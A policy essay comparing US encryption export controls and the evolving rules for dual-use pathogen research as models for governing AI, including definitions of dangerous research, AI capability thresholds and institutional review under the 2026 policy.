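# Dual-use research policy and encryption export controls as precedents for dual-use AI work

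## Dual-use knowledge and the policies written for it

Dual-use knowledge can be used for both good and harm. Governments have tried to manage it in several fields, and two US attempts are closely relevant to artificial intelligence (AI). The US government enforced controls on exporting encryption through the 1970s, 80s and 90s, then largely gave them up in 2000. US rules on research with dangerous pathogens grew out of a 2004 expert report and took their latest form in July 2026. AI developers now face a similar problem, because some of their systems can help with, or carry out, work whose results could protect or harm people.

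### What "dual use" means

"Dual use" has two meanings, and people often switch between them. In arms control, it describes goods, software and technology with both civilian and military applications. The newer meaning comes from the National Research Council's *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism* (2004), usually called the Fink report after the committee's chair, Gerald Fink. It contrasts using a technology for human betterment with misusing it, whether by a soldier or a terrorist. *Governance of Dual Use Research in the Life Sciences* (Revill, Husbands and Bowman, 2018) points out that governments now often use laws written for the older meaning to oversee research that is dual use in the newer one. Encryption controls are based on the arms-control meaning and pathogen rules on the Fink report's, while AI systems can be dual use in both senses.

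Taken broadly, the newer meaning covers an enormous amount of science. Evans (2022) argued in *When All Research Is Dual Use* that it covers all of it, and that a government that watches only a list of known pathogens will miss threats that arise elsewhere. He is probably right that the surprises will come from outside the list. But a rule that treats every project as suspect doesn't help reviewers decide which ones need scrutiny, and US officials settled on a much narrower category called dual-use research of concern (DURC). It covers life-science research reasonably expected to yield knowledge or products that others could directly misapply to cause serious harm.

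Dual-use cases are fairly easy when the benefit and the danger are in separate products, because a government can allow one and restrict the other. For example, a company can sell a vaccine while keeping the virus locked away. Cases are hard when the beneficial result is itself the hazardous knowledge. The risk that arises from the spread of true information is called an information hazard.

Suppose a laboratory writes a paper showing which genetic changes let an animal virus spread between mammals. A public health agency that samples viruses on farms could use it to watch for those changes and prepare before an outbreak, but someone who wants to cause an outbreak could use it to learn which changes to aim for. Both need the same few lines, so an editor who cuts them to stop an attacker also keeps them from the agency. The bird flu papers of 2011 set off a long dispute over this problem.

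A second example, from drug discovery, involves a dangerous ability more than a dangerous finding. Researchers at a US pharmaceutical company had built AI models to predict whether a molecule is toxic, so that chemists could avoid toxic ones. An invitation to a security conference led them to ask what would happen if they used the models to find toxic molecules instead. Evans recounts that in under six hours they had 40,000 molecules that were likely lethal, including the nerve agent VX and many new compounds predicted to be more potent than known chemical weapons. Although the researchers had worked with neurotoxins and Ebola, they wrote that the thought of this kind of misuse "had never previously struck" them.

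King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022), an announcement from a co-author's university, described the work as a thought experiment that became a computational proof. The work produced only predicted molecules, and turning a prediction into a weapon would take a good deal of difficult chemistry. Still, a model has to recognise toxic molecules to avoid them, so nobody could have built the useful version without building most of the dangerous one.

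The Biological Weapons Convention, the 1972 treaty that bans these weapons, sorts such work by purpose instead, allowing research for peaceful or protective ends. The National Research Council committee found that this distinction is hard to make in basic research, because the techniques are the same whatever the purpose. Many of the methods for developing weakened live vaccines, for example, also have offensive applications.

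### The two precedents

The US leaves most research open by default. The 1982 Corson report examined whether Soviet access to American university research justified new controls, and concluded that for the largest share of that research, openness had greater benefits than control. In 1985 President Reagan issued a directive under which the government either classifies federally funded fundamental research or leaves it unrestricted as far as possible. Later administrations reaffirmed the directive (National Academies, *Dual Use Research of Concern in the Life Sciences*, 2017). Encryption and pathogen research are two fields where officials wanted to control knowledge they had not classified.

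*Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) draws lessons for AI from security agreements on nuclear, chemical and biological technology, and from export controls. But nuclear policy relies on the scarcity of fissile material, and the National Research Council committee thought it futile to imagine restricting physical access to pathogens and biotechnology in the same way. Encryption and pathogen research are closer to AI because so much of the danger lies in what people know and can copy.

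| Year | Field | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 1977 | Encryption | The US adopts a federal encryption standard, while exports still need a licence |
| 1996 | Encryption | Most commercial encryption moves from munitions rules to Commerce Department control |
| 2000 | Encryption | The government drops most limits on exporting retail and open-source products |
| 2004 | Pathogens | The Fink report appears; officials draft the charge of the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) |
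| 2012 | Pathogens | The first federal DURC policy takes effect |
| 2014 | Pathogens | A second DURC policy gives duties to institutions; a funding pause begins for some gain-of-function research |
| 2017 | Pathogens | A review framework for enhanced potential pandemic pathogens (P3CO) ends the pause |
| 2024 | Pathogens | A single policy merges the earlier rules and recommends voluntary review of some computational models |
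| 2025 | Pathogens | Executive Order 14292 suspends some federal funding and orders a new policy |
| 2026 | Pathogens | The new policy replaces those of 2012, 2014, 2017 and 2024 |

(Gain-of-function research gives an organism new or enhanced properties. The disputed part makes pathogens more transmissible, more harmful or harder to treat.)

US encryption controls loosened over time, while pathogen research policy tightened. US law at first treated encryption as a munition, so exporting it without approval was a crime, but eventually allowed the export of most commercial products. In pathogen research, the Fink committee declined to look for ways to identify and prohibit areas of research, and instead proposed more oversight and channels of communication between scientists and government agencies. Twenty-two years later, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences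 Research* (2026) declared that some research should not happen at home or abroad "in any circumstance", and barred federal funding for it. Much of that policy has yet to be implemented. Agencies have until January 2027 to issue their guidance, and the 2025 suspension stays in force until they have done so and set up the new reviews.

The instruments also differ. Export law applied to anyone who wanted to send encryption abroad, regardless of who had funded its development, whereas the pathogen policies work mainly through conditions on federal funding.

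### Three ways AI meets research

Discussions of AI and dangerous research often run together three things that call for different policies.

One is research *about* AI that may itself be dangerous. Humans do the work, and the hazardous result concerns a model. *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology* (Hanke, Rath and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that further training on viral data can improve an openly published biological model at tasks relevant to misuse. That is a finding about machine learning, and researchers can obtain it without handling a virus. A policy that defines danger by organisms and laboratory procedures will tend not to cover it.

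Another is an AI tool that helps human researchers, as the toxicity models did. The usual measure of its risk is uplift, which is how much more a person can do towards a harmful end with the system than without it. The evidence on uplift is mixed. AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* describes a test of 322 questions on troubleshooting laboratory work, written with 57 expert virologists. Several language models outperformed most of the human experts on it, but high scores on written questions may not translate into useful help in the laboratory. Homeland Security News Wire's *A Startup Wants to Fight AI Bioweapons with AI* (2026) summarises an analysis by the research groups SecureBio and RAND of a 2025 trial in which novices did laboratory work with AI help. According to the analysis, the models frequently gave them incorrect advice. The trial used the models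 of its time, so it doesn't show how much today's models would help.

An AI system can also do the research itself. A person may set a goal, but the system picks the experiments, runs or orders them, reads the results and decides what to try next. *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models* (Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes tools that assist novices from tools whose makers aim to take humans out of the loop entirely. Hanke and colleagues describe developers connecting biological models to AI agents (programs that plan and act towards a goal) and to automated laboratories, so that cycles of design, building, testing and learning run quickly.

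It is unclear how the older policies apply in this last case, because they rely on a human researcher knowing what the experiment is for. Under the U.S. Government's 2026 policy, a principal investigator must determine before applying for funds whether the proposed work meets the definition of dangerous research, and attest to that in writing. If an AI system chose the experiment an hour ago, it is not obvious what the investigator could honestly attest to.

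The same policy mostly does not restrict computational research. It applies when a proposal would create or modify a dangerous biological agent that came out of in silico research (research done wholly by computation). The computational work is prohibited only if it involves a foreign country, institution or person that the government has listed as a concern. Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reported that officials will convene a group to monitor AI in biology and have not cut off its funding. This approach is defensible, since a design on a screen can't infect anyone. But the formal check comes only when somebody proposes to make the agent, and the knowledge already exists by then.

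### Useful means dangerous, for some tasks

For some tasks, such as finding software flaws, a system becomes useful and dangerous at the same point, without the long interval between the two that developers would like. Someone has to find a flaw before a maintainer can repair it, and the description the maintainer needs is also where an intruder would start. A system is of little use to either of them until it can find serious flaws, and then it is valuable to both.

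Biological design has the same structure. According to Hanke and colleagues, a model that can design antibodies against an influenza protein can equally help someone make viral proteins bind better to host cells. Scientific American's *Scientists are using AI to design new viruses. Should they be?* reports that researchers have used AI to create real, previously unknown viruses that infect bacteria. They are more than 90 percent similar to known viruses, and viruses of this kind might one day treat infections, but there is concern that a similar approach could work for small viruses with pandemic potential.

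This complicates a common industry promise to apply stronger safeguards once a system reaches a capability threshold, meaning a stated level of dangerous ability. If the system becomes useful at about the same point, the developer reaches the threshold just as customers start to want the product. One way around this is to leave out sensitive training data. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) reports that some developers of biological models have voluntarily excluded virology data. But a model trained without viral sequences is worse at predicting the effects of viral mutations, which also makes it less useful to vaccine designers. The alternative is managed access, which keeps the sensitive ability intact but gives it only to vetted people, so the problem becomes deciding whom to trust.

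None of this holds for AI in general. Hanke and colleagues say that most biological AI models to date pose no substantial risk, and they want any review to apply to only a small fraction of them.

### Four questions for any precedent

Encryption licensing and pathogen review each depended on particular conditions, and a similar policy for AI may do very little without them. Four questions help test whether a policy suits AI. A policy that fails one of these tests might still slow the spread of a dangerous result or set a norm, but it can't be relied on to keep that result from people who would misuse it.

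1. Can people recognise the dangerous work in advance? Review before the fact depends on this. The National Research Council committee doubted that anyone could draw the line between legitimate and prohibited research beforehand in categorical terms, though it did name seven kinds of experiment that deserved a closer look. With AI, much depends on the type of model. Hanke and colleagues give the example of EVEScape, which its developers built specifically to predict viral mutations that escape the immune system, so a reviewer could have seen the concern in the proposal. In a general-purpose model, dangerous abilities can emerge without anyone intending them.

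2. Is someone placed to check it? In 2004, the Fink committee found that no national or international body had the authority to weigh a proposed experiment's risks against its benefits before the work began. Later policies gave that job to universities and funding agencies. Biological AI models are now roughly where pathogen research was then: Hanke and colleagues found no legally binding requirements or standard framework for reducing their misuse, and cite a survey of more than 1,100 models in which fewer than 1.5 percent had any safeguards. For an AI system doing research, the checker also has to be there at the right moment, which could be any hour of the day.

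3. Does that person have leverage? A reviewer whose refusal costs nothing is an adviser. Under the U.S. Government's 2026 policy, a violation can cost an institution its current federal funding and up to five years of eligibility for federal life-science money, which is a serious threat to a university. For a company that takes no federal money it is hardly a threat at all, and officials acknowledge in the policy that stopping all such research will take new legislation. The leading AI developers live mostly on private capital.

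4. Does a refusal stop the knowledge, or does it spread anyway? With biological information and tools so widely distributed, the National Research Council committee concluded, regulating only US researchers would have little effect. Encryption controls ran into the same difficulty once programmers could post their code on the internet. The AI case that matters most here is the open-weight model, whose developer publishes the trained parameters so that anyone can run and alter it. Nobody can recall such a model or add safeguards to the copies afterwards, which is one reason why Hanke and colleagues want the review to happen before training starts.

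## Deciding which work counts as dangerous

Reviewing or restricting dangerous research requires a rule for recognising it. US advisers and officials wrote six such rules for pathogen research between 2004 and 2026, mostly to fix faults in earlier ones. Some name the organisms they cover, and others describe outcomes, such as a virus becoming easier to catch. A list is predictable because anyone can check whether an organism is on it, but it leaves out new organisms. An outcome test can cover these, but people have to predict an experiment's results, and they may disagree.

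### From seven experiments to fifteen agents

The National Research Council's Fink report identified dangerous work by its potential outcomes. It listed seven kinds of experiment, including those that would make an infectious agent more lethal or a vaccine ineffective. It proposed requiring researchers to get approval for these experiments from Institutional Biosafety Committees, which already oversaw genetic engineering at some 400 US institutions.

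The seven descriptions were too broad, since plenty of ordinary microbiology changes how a pathogen spreads or which drugs it resists. So in 2007 the NSABB created a narrower category, dual-use research of concern. Its criterion, which the National Academies quote, depends on what scientists can "reasonably" anticipate and what could be "directly misapplied by others".

The phrase "reasonably anticipated" in the criterion holds researchers to what a competent scientist could foresee, so they aren't at fault for a surprise. "Directly" excludes findings that would take years of further work to turn into a weapon. Because the criterion concerns misapplication "by others", it covers deliberate misuse but not the accidental escape of a virus from a laboratory.

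The board also revised the seven outcomes, and its version has lasted. The 2026 policy uses nearly the same ones.

| Subject | Fink report, 2004 | NSABB, 2007 | 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | Makes a pathogen more virulent, or a harmless microbe virulent | Enhances the harmful consequences of an agent or toxin | As in 2007, and includes creating mirror organisms (hypothetical life built from mirror-image molecules) |
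| Immunity | Shows how to make a vaccine ineffective | Disrupts immunity or immunisation without clinical or agricultural justification | Disrupts a beneficial immune response or an immunisation |
| Treatment and detection | Two separate kinds: confers drug resistance; helps an agent evade detection | Confers resistance to prevention or treatment, or helps an agent evade detection | As in 2007 |
| Spread | Makes a pathogen more transmissible | Increases stability, transmissibility or ability to disseminate | As in 2007 |
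| Hosts | Alters a pathogen's host range | Alters host range or tropism (which tissues an agent infects) | As in 2007 |
| Weapons | Enables someone to weaponise an agent or toxin | None | None |
| Susceptibility | None | Makes a host population more susceptible | As in 2007 |
| New or lost agents | None | Generates a novel pathogen or toxin, or reconstitutes an extinct one | Generates or reconstitutes an eradicated or extinct agent |

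The first federal DURC policy, announced in 2012 during the dispute over the bird flu papers, added a list of 15 agents and toxins. It applied only to work that both involved one of these and had one of seven effects, which were similar to the board's. The list included anthrax, plague, Ebola, the smallpox viruses, foot-and-mouth disease and highly pathogenic bird flu. The 2014 policy used the same test and gave universities the job of applying it.

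The 2007 criterion was hard to apply because it left each biologist to judge what somebody else might directly misapply. With the list, most could stop after checking their organism, because the policy didn't cover it.

But the list was soon out of date. In October 2014 the government paused funding for some gain-of-function work on influenza, SARS and MERS. Coronaviruses cause SARS and MERS, but the list of 15 agents included none. The policy could therefore have missed coronavirus research that worried the White House enough to pause its funding, even though it was written to identify such work.

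Pannu and colleagues give a more general reason to distrust lists. Researchers now often use parts of one organism to give new traits to another, so a reviewer may learn little about the result from the name of the starting organism. They also warn that a list can give people a false sense of security, but they think lists are useful for controlling access to whole organisms, such as through export controls, where an official has to decide whether a particular vial may leave the country.

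### Defining a pathogen by its potential

The 2017 framework used definitions instead of a list. It covered proposals to create, transfer or use enhanced potential pandemic pathogens. A potential pandemic pathogen is one that is likely both to spread widely and uncontrollably among people and to cause serious illness or death. It is enhanced if it results from work that increased a pathogen's transmissibility or virulence.

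The 2017 category also addressed the gap around accidents. According to the National Academies, serious safety lapses at federal laboratories in the summer of 2014 helped shift the debate from misuse towards laboratory safety. A virus that could start a pandemic is dangerous whether someone steals it or it escapes, and the category applied in both cases.

The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (2023) found that some research involving pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential could be overlooked. One likely reason is that a pathogen had to be both highly transmissible and highly virulent to be covered. A virus that spread very easily but killed only a small share of the people it infected might not qualify, even though it could kill many people in total. The board also advised reviewers to judge the pathogen an experiment might produce, whatever method the researchers planned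 to use.

The *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Dual Use Research of Concern* (2024) combined a list with an outcome test and had two categories. Category 1, the successor to DURC, had a longer list of agents and nine outcomes. It also replaced the word "directly" with a more concrete standard. In the version the University of Utah gave its researchers, the results had to be capable of causing harm "with no — or only minor — modification".

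Category 2 covered pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential, and reviewers were to give it priority. It had no list of starting organisms. It explicitly included making a potential pandemic pathogen from something that had not been one, as well as enhancing an existing one.

This division looks sensible, because the list made routine cases predictable and the open-ended category covered the rare project that could cause a pandemic. But there is no record of how well it worked. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025) reports that the White House ordered the policy revised or replaced on 5 May 2025, one day before it was due to take effect. Institutions had already prepared to follow the policy.

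### The 2026 definition

The U.S. Government's 2026 policy prohibits federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", which it defines by three conditions. The research must use a biological agent. It must seek, achieve or have a substantial risk of achieving one of the seven outcomes in the table. And it must be capable of causing "significant negative societal consequences".

Each condition is broad. A biological agent can be any microorganism or infectious material that can harm a person, animal, plant "or other living organism", or spoil food, water or equipment. The consequences can affect public health, agriculture, the economy, national security or the environment. Examples include a surge in hospital admissions and trade losses in a farm commodity. Smaller effects in several sectors, including tourism, hunting and fishing, can be added together. An information hazard can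 also count. The definition no longer includes the phrase "directly misapplied by others", so it covers accidents as well as misuse.

Cobb (2026), in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, describes the change as a move from a limited list of regulated pathogens to an approach centred on potential consequences. That is true of the DURC rules, but the rules for pandemic pathogens had used an outcome test since 2017. The larger change to the pandemic pathogen rules is that work meeting the definition now faces a ban.

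Research that only might lead to one of the outcomes belongs to another category, "potential" dangerous gain-of-function research. Agencies can fund it if an outside body first finds that it doesn't meet the definition of prohibited research.

The day after the policy's release, the American Society for Microbiology called the distinction "ambiguous as written" (ASM, 2026). It warned that broad definitions and a high penalty would shut down work the country needs to respond to outbreaks.

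The policy's text supports the complaint about ambiguity. Work is prohibited if it has a "substantial risk" of a listed outcome. An outcome counts as potential if experts would expect it with "a non-trivial likelihood", which excludes results that are technically possible but highly unlikely. The policy gives no figure or example to show where a non-trivial likelihood becomes a substantial risk. It also requires a risk mitigation plan for potential dangerous research, but defines that plan as "not a plan on how to allow for the performance of" such research. A scientist could reasonably wonder whether potential dangerous research is permitted at all.

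Wain-Hobson (2026), who writes about risky virology for the group Biosafety Now, called the society's main objection "nonsense". He pointed out that the seven outcomes go back to the Fink report, so microbiologists have had more than twenty years to get used to them. He also welcomed the breadth, because no lists can cover everything biology will produce. He thought principal investigators were the right people to judge their own work, since they can foresee its results better than any government official.

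Most of the outcomes are old, but they used to matter less. The Fink committee wanted them to lead to a review, and from 2012 they applied to only 15 agents. Now they can end a project and cause an institution to lose its funding. A vague boundary does little harm when the worst result is an unnecessary review. It does much more harm when one side of the boundary is a ban, because a cautious scientist will stay well away from it and drop some work that was allowed.

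Agencies could fix much of this in the guidance they still have to write. RAND's *A Standardized Framework for Assessing High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) recommends that they adopt a transparent decision framework with objective criteria for the prohibited category. Such a framework would restore some of the predictability of a list without naming organisms.

### Designs that exist only on a computer

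The U.S. Government's 2026 policy has a separate clause for purely computational research. Under this clause, even designing a new biological agent on a computer meets the policy's definition of dangerous research only if scientists propose to make the agent or a listed foreign entity takes part.

The exception for foreign entities is hard to apply for now, because officials have until mid-November 2026 to draw up the lists. This clause is also in tension with the rest of the definition. An information hazard can count as a significant negative consequence, and investigators must consider informational risks when they assess a proposal. Yet the clause does not restrict a dangerous design on a computer, which is purely information. If a laboratory experiment and a computer model both showed which mutations would help a virus spread, only the experiment could be prohibited for revealing them.

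The line between design and manufacture is at least clear. An agency can tell from a proposal whether a team plans to make something, without assessing the model that designed it.

A harmless example shows how the successive definitions work. In *Governance strategies for biological AI*, Lu and Lewis describe Evo 2, an openly published model that can design new genomes up to the size of a bacterium's. Suppose a federally funded US team uses a similar model to design a phage, a virus that infects only bacteria. The phage attacks several strains of a bacterium that causes hospital infections, and the team plans to make it and test it as a treatment.

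Under the 2014 policy, the team checks whether the work involves any of the 15 listed agents, which an administrator with no training in virology could do in a minute. Neither the phage nor the hospital bacterium is on the list, so the policy doesn't apply.

Under the 2024 policy, the phage is outside Category 1 because it isn't a listed agent, and outside Category 2 because it can't infect people and so has no pandemic potential. The answer is the same, but reaching it requires knowing what a phage is. The policy's voluntary guidance on computational models would have been a reason to consider what else the design model could produce.

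Applying the 2026 policy takes longer. The team can design the phage freely, but its proposal to make one has to be checked against the three conditions. The phage kills a bacterium, which is a living organism, so on a literal reading the phage is a biological agent. If the design started from a natural phage and lets it infect more strains, the team has altered its host range, which is one of the seven outcomes. The project falls outside the policy only because of the third condition, since killing a hospital bacterium is very unlikely to cause significant negative consequences for society. The answer would be less obvious for a phage that destroyed bacteria used in making cheese, because economic and agricultural losses also count.

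All three policies let the phage through, but the 2026 policy requires an expert judgement that the 2014 policy did not. A quick check against the 2014 list also lets through a computer-designed coronavirus that spreads more easily among people than its natural relative, which is a mistake. The 2024 and 2026 definitions could both cover this virus.

A virus with no close natural relative would be harder to classify under the 2026 policy. Most of the policy's seven outcomes describe a change to an existing agent or its hosts, and the last concerns eradicated or extinct agents. The NSABB's 2007 wording included novel pathogens, but the 2012 policy dropped them and the 2026 policy still omits them. Reviewers would probably treat a dangerous new design as enhancing harmful consequences, since the policy puts mirror organisms under that heading. Restoring novel pathogens to the wording would improve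 the policy, because AI models are making entirely new designs more likely.

### Classifying an AI system by what it can do

AI developers have written their own definitions as capability thresholds. The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets two thresholds. A system at the High level could amplify existing routes to severe harm, while one at the Critical level could open new ones. OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (September 2026) that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level, which it did in cybersecurity. Pannu and colleagues quote an earlier definition of Critical for biological and similar threats. One way to meet it was for a model connected to laboratory equipment to complete the whole engineering or synthesis cycle for a dangerous agent without human intervention.

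Anthropic's thresholds for chemical and biological weapons are CB-1, which covers help with known weapons, and CB-2, which covers help with novel ones. Like the 2026 pathogen policy, they leave room for judgement. In its system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026), Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without its safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that the model had not crossed CB-2.

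A numerical threshold is easier to apply but may measure the wrong thing. Pannu and colleagues describe an early Anthropic threshold of a 25 percent gain in accuracy on advanced bioweapons questions, compared with using Google alone. Anyone with the test could check the result, but Anthropic had not disclosed the exact questions, and someone who can answer them may not be able to design a pathogen.

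Computing power is another simple measure. A 2023 US executive order, which the Trump administration revoked in January 2025, required developers to report models trained mainly on biological sequences if training used more than 10²³ operations. The 2025 export rule for AI models also had a computing threshold. Such thresholds have the same strengths and weaknesses as a pathogen list. Developers know in advance whether a model will exceed the threshold, but the amount of computation is only a rough guide to whether the model can do anything dangerous.

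Pannu and colleagues propose a closer equivalent to the DURC definitions. They match each category of dangerous research that biologists have already defined to an AI ability, which they call a dual-use capability of concern. For example, the category of research that disrupts immunity corresponds to a model's ability to generate viral variants that evade immunity. This capability was the only one of their examples that researchers had fully demonstrated and validated by 2025.

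Under this proposal, evaluators would test for these abilities without tying the tests to particular pathogens. They would start with abilities that could help cause a pandemic, as in Category 2 of the 2024 policy. Developers would decide beforehand what score is unacceptable and what they would do if a model reached it, such as removing dangerous information from the model or restricting who can use it.

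The thresholds and this proposal classify a system by what it can do, whereas DURC classifies a project by what it will do. Classifying by capability has advantages for AI. A university can ask a virologist what she plans to do next year, but a general-purpose model may have millions of users and no single plan to review. A capability test doesn't depend on users being honest about their aims. It can also reveal an ability the developer never intended, if somebody thinks to test for it.

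The main loss is context, because a reviewer who looks at a project can consider its purpose, the people involved and the laboratory's precautions. The same ability can serve different purposes, so a developer who blocks the design of viral genomes to stop an attacker also blocks the phage team. The assessment also comes later, since a developer can measure an ability only after training has produced it, whereas a funding agency can refuse a dangerous project before it starts. A model may also become more capable when someone connects it to other tools, and Pannu and colleagues noted that none of the small studies published by then had measured how such combinations change the risk.

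Evaluators can test a language model by asking it questions, but the only sure way to find out whether a genome designed by a biological model works is to make it. Testing for a dangerous ability this way would mean doing the kind of experiment the DURC rules exist to control. The US government has asked for "peaceful proxy" tests, which would measure the ability on something safe. A phage could be a proxy, although success with one wouldn't prove that a model could design a virus that infects people.

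### Applying DURC to language models

A more direct approach is to keep the DURC criteria and reword them for AI. *Dual Use Concerns of Generative AI and Large Language Models* (Grinbaum and Adomaitis, 2023) gives each of the NSABB's seven categories a digital counterpart. Disrupting immunity becomes language models outpacing defences such as watermarks and fact-checking. Altering a pathogen's host range becomes making misuse easier, so that more people can attempt it. Generating a novel pathogen becomes producing new types of harm or toxic language.

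They conclude that research on language models and generative AI counts as dual-use research of concern (DURC). They don't want to prohibit it, but they recommend standard tests for deliberate abuse, independent testers who look for unintended harm, and publication of the results alongside the model. They also think the label has political value as a sign that society recognises how much influence these systems have.

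Their version covers a whole field, so reviewers can't use it to pick out the few projects that need scrutiny. Some of the analogies are also loose. Biologists can measure a pathogen's host range in an experiment, but the cost of misusing a language model depends on prices, the user's skills and what other tools are available. A reviewer would find it hard to decide which language models meet the criterion.

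Grinbaum and Adomaitis acknowledge other difficulties. The pathogen guidelines asked scientists to consider scenarios that were "highly unlikely but still credible", and Grinbaum and Adomaitis think this wording suited regulators and lawyers better than working biologists. They also note that a language model's benefits are hard to assess because it has no specific purpose, and that public funders can't put their usual pressure on privately funded developers. The capability thresholds avoid this last problem because developers apply them to their own models, but this means that the company that wants to sell a model also decides whether it is dangerous.

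Lu and Lewis object to the dual-use framing as a whole. They argue that it leads governments to focus on preventing the worst risks and to treat the benefits as whatever is left over. They say governments should also pursue the benefits directly, by funding work the market neglects, such as new antibiotics and treatments for very rare diseases, and by building large public collections of biological data for training models.

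The definitions partly support this criticism. In the phage example, the chance of a new treatment for hospital infections did not affect whether the 2014 or 2024 policy applied. Under a footnote in the 2026 policy, officials should weigh a contribution to medical countermeasures against the possible harm, but producing a treatment would still require someone to pay for the research.

More funding wouldn't settle which models or projects need restrictions. Lu and Lewis propose that governments develop standard benchmarks for the risks of biological AI, offer centralised testing so that the cost doesn't fall on each developer, and possibly make the tests compulsory. To write those benchmarks, officials would need to decide which abilities are dangerous and how much of each is too much.

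## Who reviews the work

A definition of dangerous research has no effect until someone applies it to a particular proposal. The scientist who wrote the proposal usually understands it best, followed by colleagues in the same field, but most of them want the work to go ahead. Outsiders have less at stake but may not notice the danger. US pathogen policy has dealt with this problem in several ways since 2004, and AI developers and their outside testers now face a similar one.

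### Self-governance in layers

The Fink committee wanted several groups to review the same work at different stages. Professional societies would teach scientists about misuse so that they could recognise a worrying experiment while planning it. The Institutional Biosafety Committee at their university would then review any experiment in the seven categories. If it couldn't settle a case, it could refer it to an expert panel at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research. Once there were results, scientists and journal editors would decide for themselves whether to publish them in full. A new national board, which became the NSABB, would advise the government and keep the guidance up to date.

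Much of this came from genetic engineering. In 1975 biologists met at Asilomar in California and agreed on precautions for experiments that combine DNA from different organisms. NIH turned these into guidelines the following year, so scientists had largely written the rules that institutions had to follow to keep their NIH funding. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposes replacing the guidelines with a policy that covers all biohazards, strengthens the role of the biosafety committees and removes red tape for low-risk research.

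The committee had practical reasons for preferring this model to regulation. It suspected that nobody could draw a clear line in advance, in which case a statute would probably have covered too much research or too little, and Congress would have been slow to amend it as biology changed. Reviewers also rely on scientists to describe their own work, and scientists are more likely to cooperate with rules they helped to write. Heavy regulation might have driven people away from the research on vaccines and treatments that the country wanted after the anthrax letters of 2001. The committee did accept the restrictions Congress had already placed on who could possess certain dangerous pathogens, known as select agents, and meant its own system to work alongside them.

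These are good arguments for involving scientists, but they don't address scientists' stake in the outcome. A biosafety committee can ask a virologist the right questions, but most of its members work for the university that would receive her grant. The government was also slow to set up review at institutions. Universities had no general duty to look for dual-use research until 2014, ten years after the Fink report.

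### An advisory board without powers

The NSABB has up to 25 voting members, from fields such as microbiology, public health, security and law. Officials from federal agencies attend but do not vote. The Secretary of Health and Human Services appoints the members, and NIH provides the staff.

The board can only give advice. It can't refuse an experiment, order a journal to cut a paper or demand records from a laboratory. It also depends on the government to send it cases. It reviewed the bird flu papers in 2011 because officials asked it to, and others then decided what to do with its advice.

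This dependence has left long gaps. The board did not meet for about two years before October 2014, even while the government was writing new rules for universities. U.S. Right to Know, a campaign group, says the debate over gain-of-function research stalled again early in the COVID-19 pandemic, as the advisers turned to more urgent public health needs. The health department reconvened the board in 2022.

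The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity has had more influence on policy than on individual projects. Officials adopted much of its definition of DURC, and its 2023 report helped shape the 2024 policy. In that report, the board found that the 2017 framework gave investigators and institutions too small a role in identifying and overseeing risky work. It thought the extra federal review was generally appropriate but the people carrying it out needed clearer guidance.

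### The 2026 review chain

The 2026 policy gives investigators and institutions a much larger role in review and requires them to sign for it. Suppose a virologist at a US university wants to find out whether a bird virus could infect cattle. She plans to grow natural strains in cattle cells, where they might adapt to the new host. A change in host range is one of the policy's seven outcomes.

Before applying for federal money, a researcher must attest in writing whether her project is, or could be, dangerous gain-of-function research. Her university must attest that her answer is correct and designate an official to certify that each application is accurate and truthful.

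If the virologist thinks her project may meet either definition, she takes it to the university's institutional review entity. The entity must have at least five members with enough expertise to judge the work and no conflicts of interest. She and the members write an initial analysis of risks and benefits before she submits the proposal. If an agency is considering funding it, they write a full assessment and a risk mitigation plan. The plan includes changes to the experiment, such as switching to a weakened strain, that would keep it from becoming prohibited research.

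The rule on conflicts of interest covers only the research under review, so five of a researcher's colleagues could serve as reviewers even though their employer would receive the grant. Officials encourage universities to include local residents among the reviewers but don't require it.

The funding agency then checks the attestations for proposals it may fund and looks for dangerous work that the university has missed. It sends research that may be dangerous to the independent third-party review body, a single panel for the whole government. The panel's members are to be officials and experts in fields ranging from molecular biology to law enforcement and ethics, again with no conflicts of interest. The target is 90 days for an ordinary review and 30 for an urgent one, such as a response to a declared outbreak.

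The U.S. Government's summary of the policy promises that this panel will be "public-facing" and impartial. The panel will publish an annual report on its recommendations, leaving out sensitive details. It should be independent of the virologist and her university, but it is less clearly independent of the government. Funding agencies set it up, officials sit on it, and it gives its recommendation to the agency considering funding the work. The policy leaves unclear whether an agency could fund a project against the panel's advice. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* includes stronger measures among its options for Congress, such as independent federal review and a ban on federal funding, and bills have already been introduced.

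If the agency funds the project, the university's review entity checks at least once a year that the virologist is following the plan. If the research may have become prohibited, she must stop immediately and notify the university and the agency within 24 hours. She can be penalised for failing to recognise the change as well as for failing to report it. The risk of penalty gives her a strong reason to watch her results closely, although it might tempt a less careful scientist to avoid measurements that could reveal a problem.

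Suppose she had said at the start that the project met neither definition. Unless agency staff disagreed after reading the proposal, the national panel would look at it only in an audit. Each year the panel may audit up to 25 percent of negative attestations, chosen at random, but there is no minimum. The audit rate will matter because audits are the main way for people outside the university and the funding agency to check these attestations.

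Even a low rate might deter false answers, because the penalty can include losing federal life-science funding for up to five years. Agencies must also write into each award that compliance is "material" to the government's payment decisions. That wording refers to the False Claims Act, under which someone who knowingly makes a false statement to obtain federal money can owe three times the government's losses. Private individuals can sue under the act on the government's behalf and keep a share of the money recovered. A technician who knew that a signed "no" was false could therefore have a financial reason to report it, and she would know much more about the experiment than an auditor.

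Funding agencies face weaker consequences than researchers and institutions. NIH Director Jay Bhattacharya wrote, in an article quoted by Nextgov, that "researchers, institutions and funders will be held accountable", but the financial penalties apply to the first two. Agencies have to keep records, submit annual reports and open their files to White House audits.

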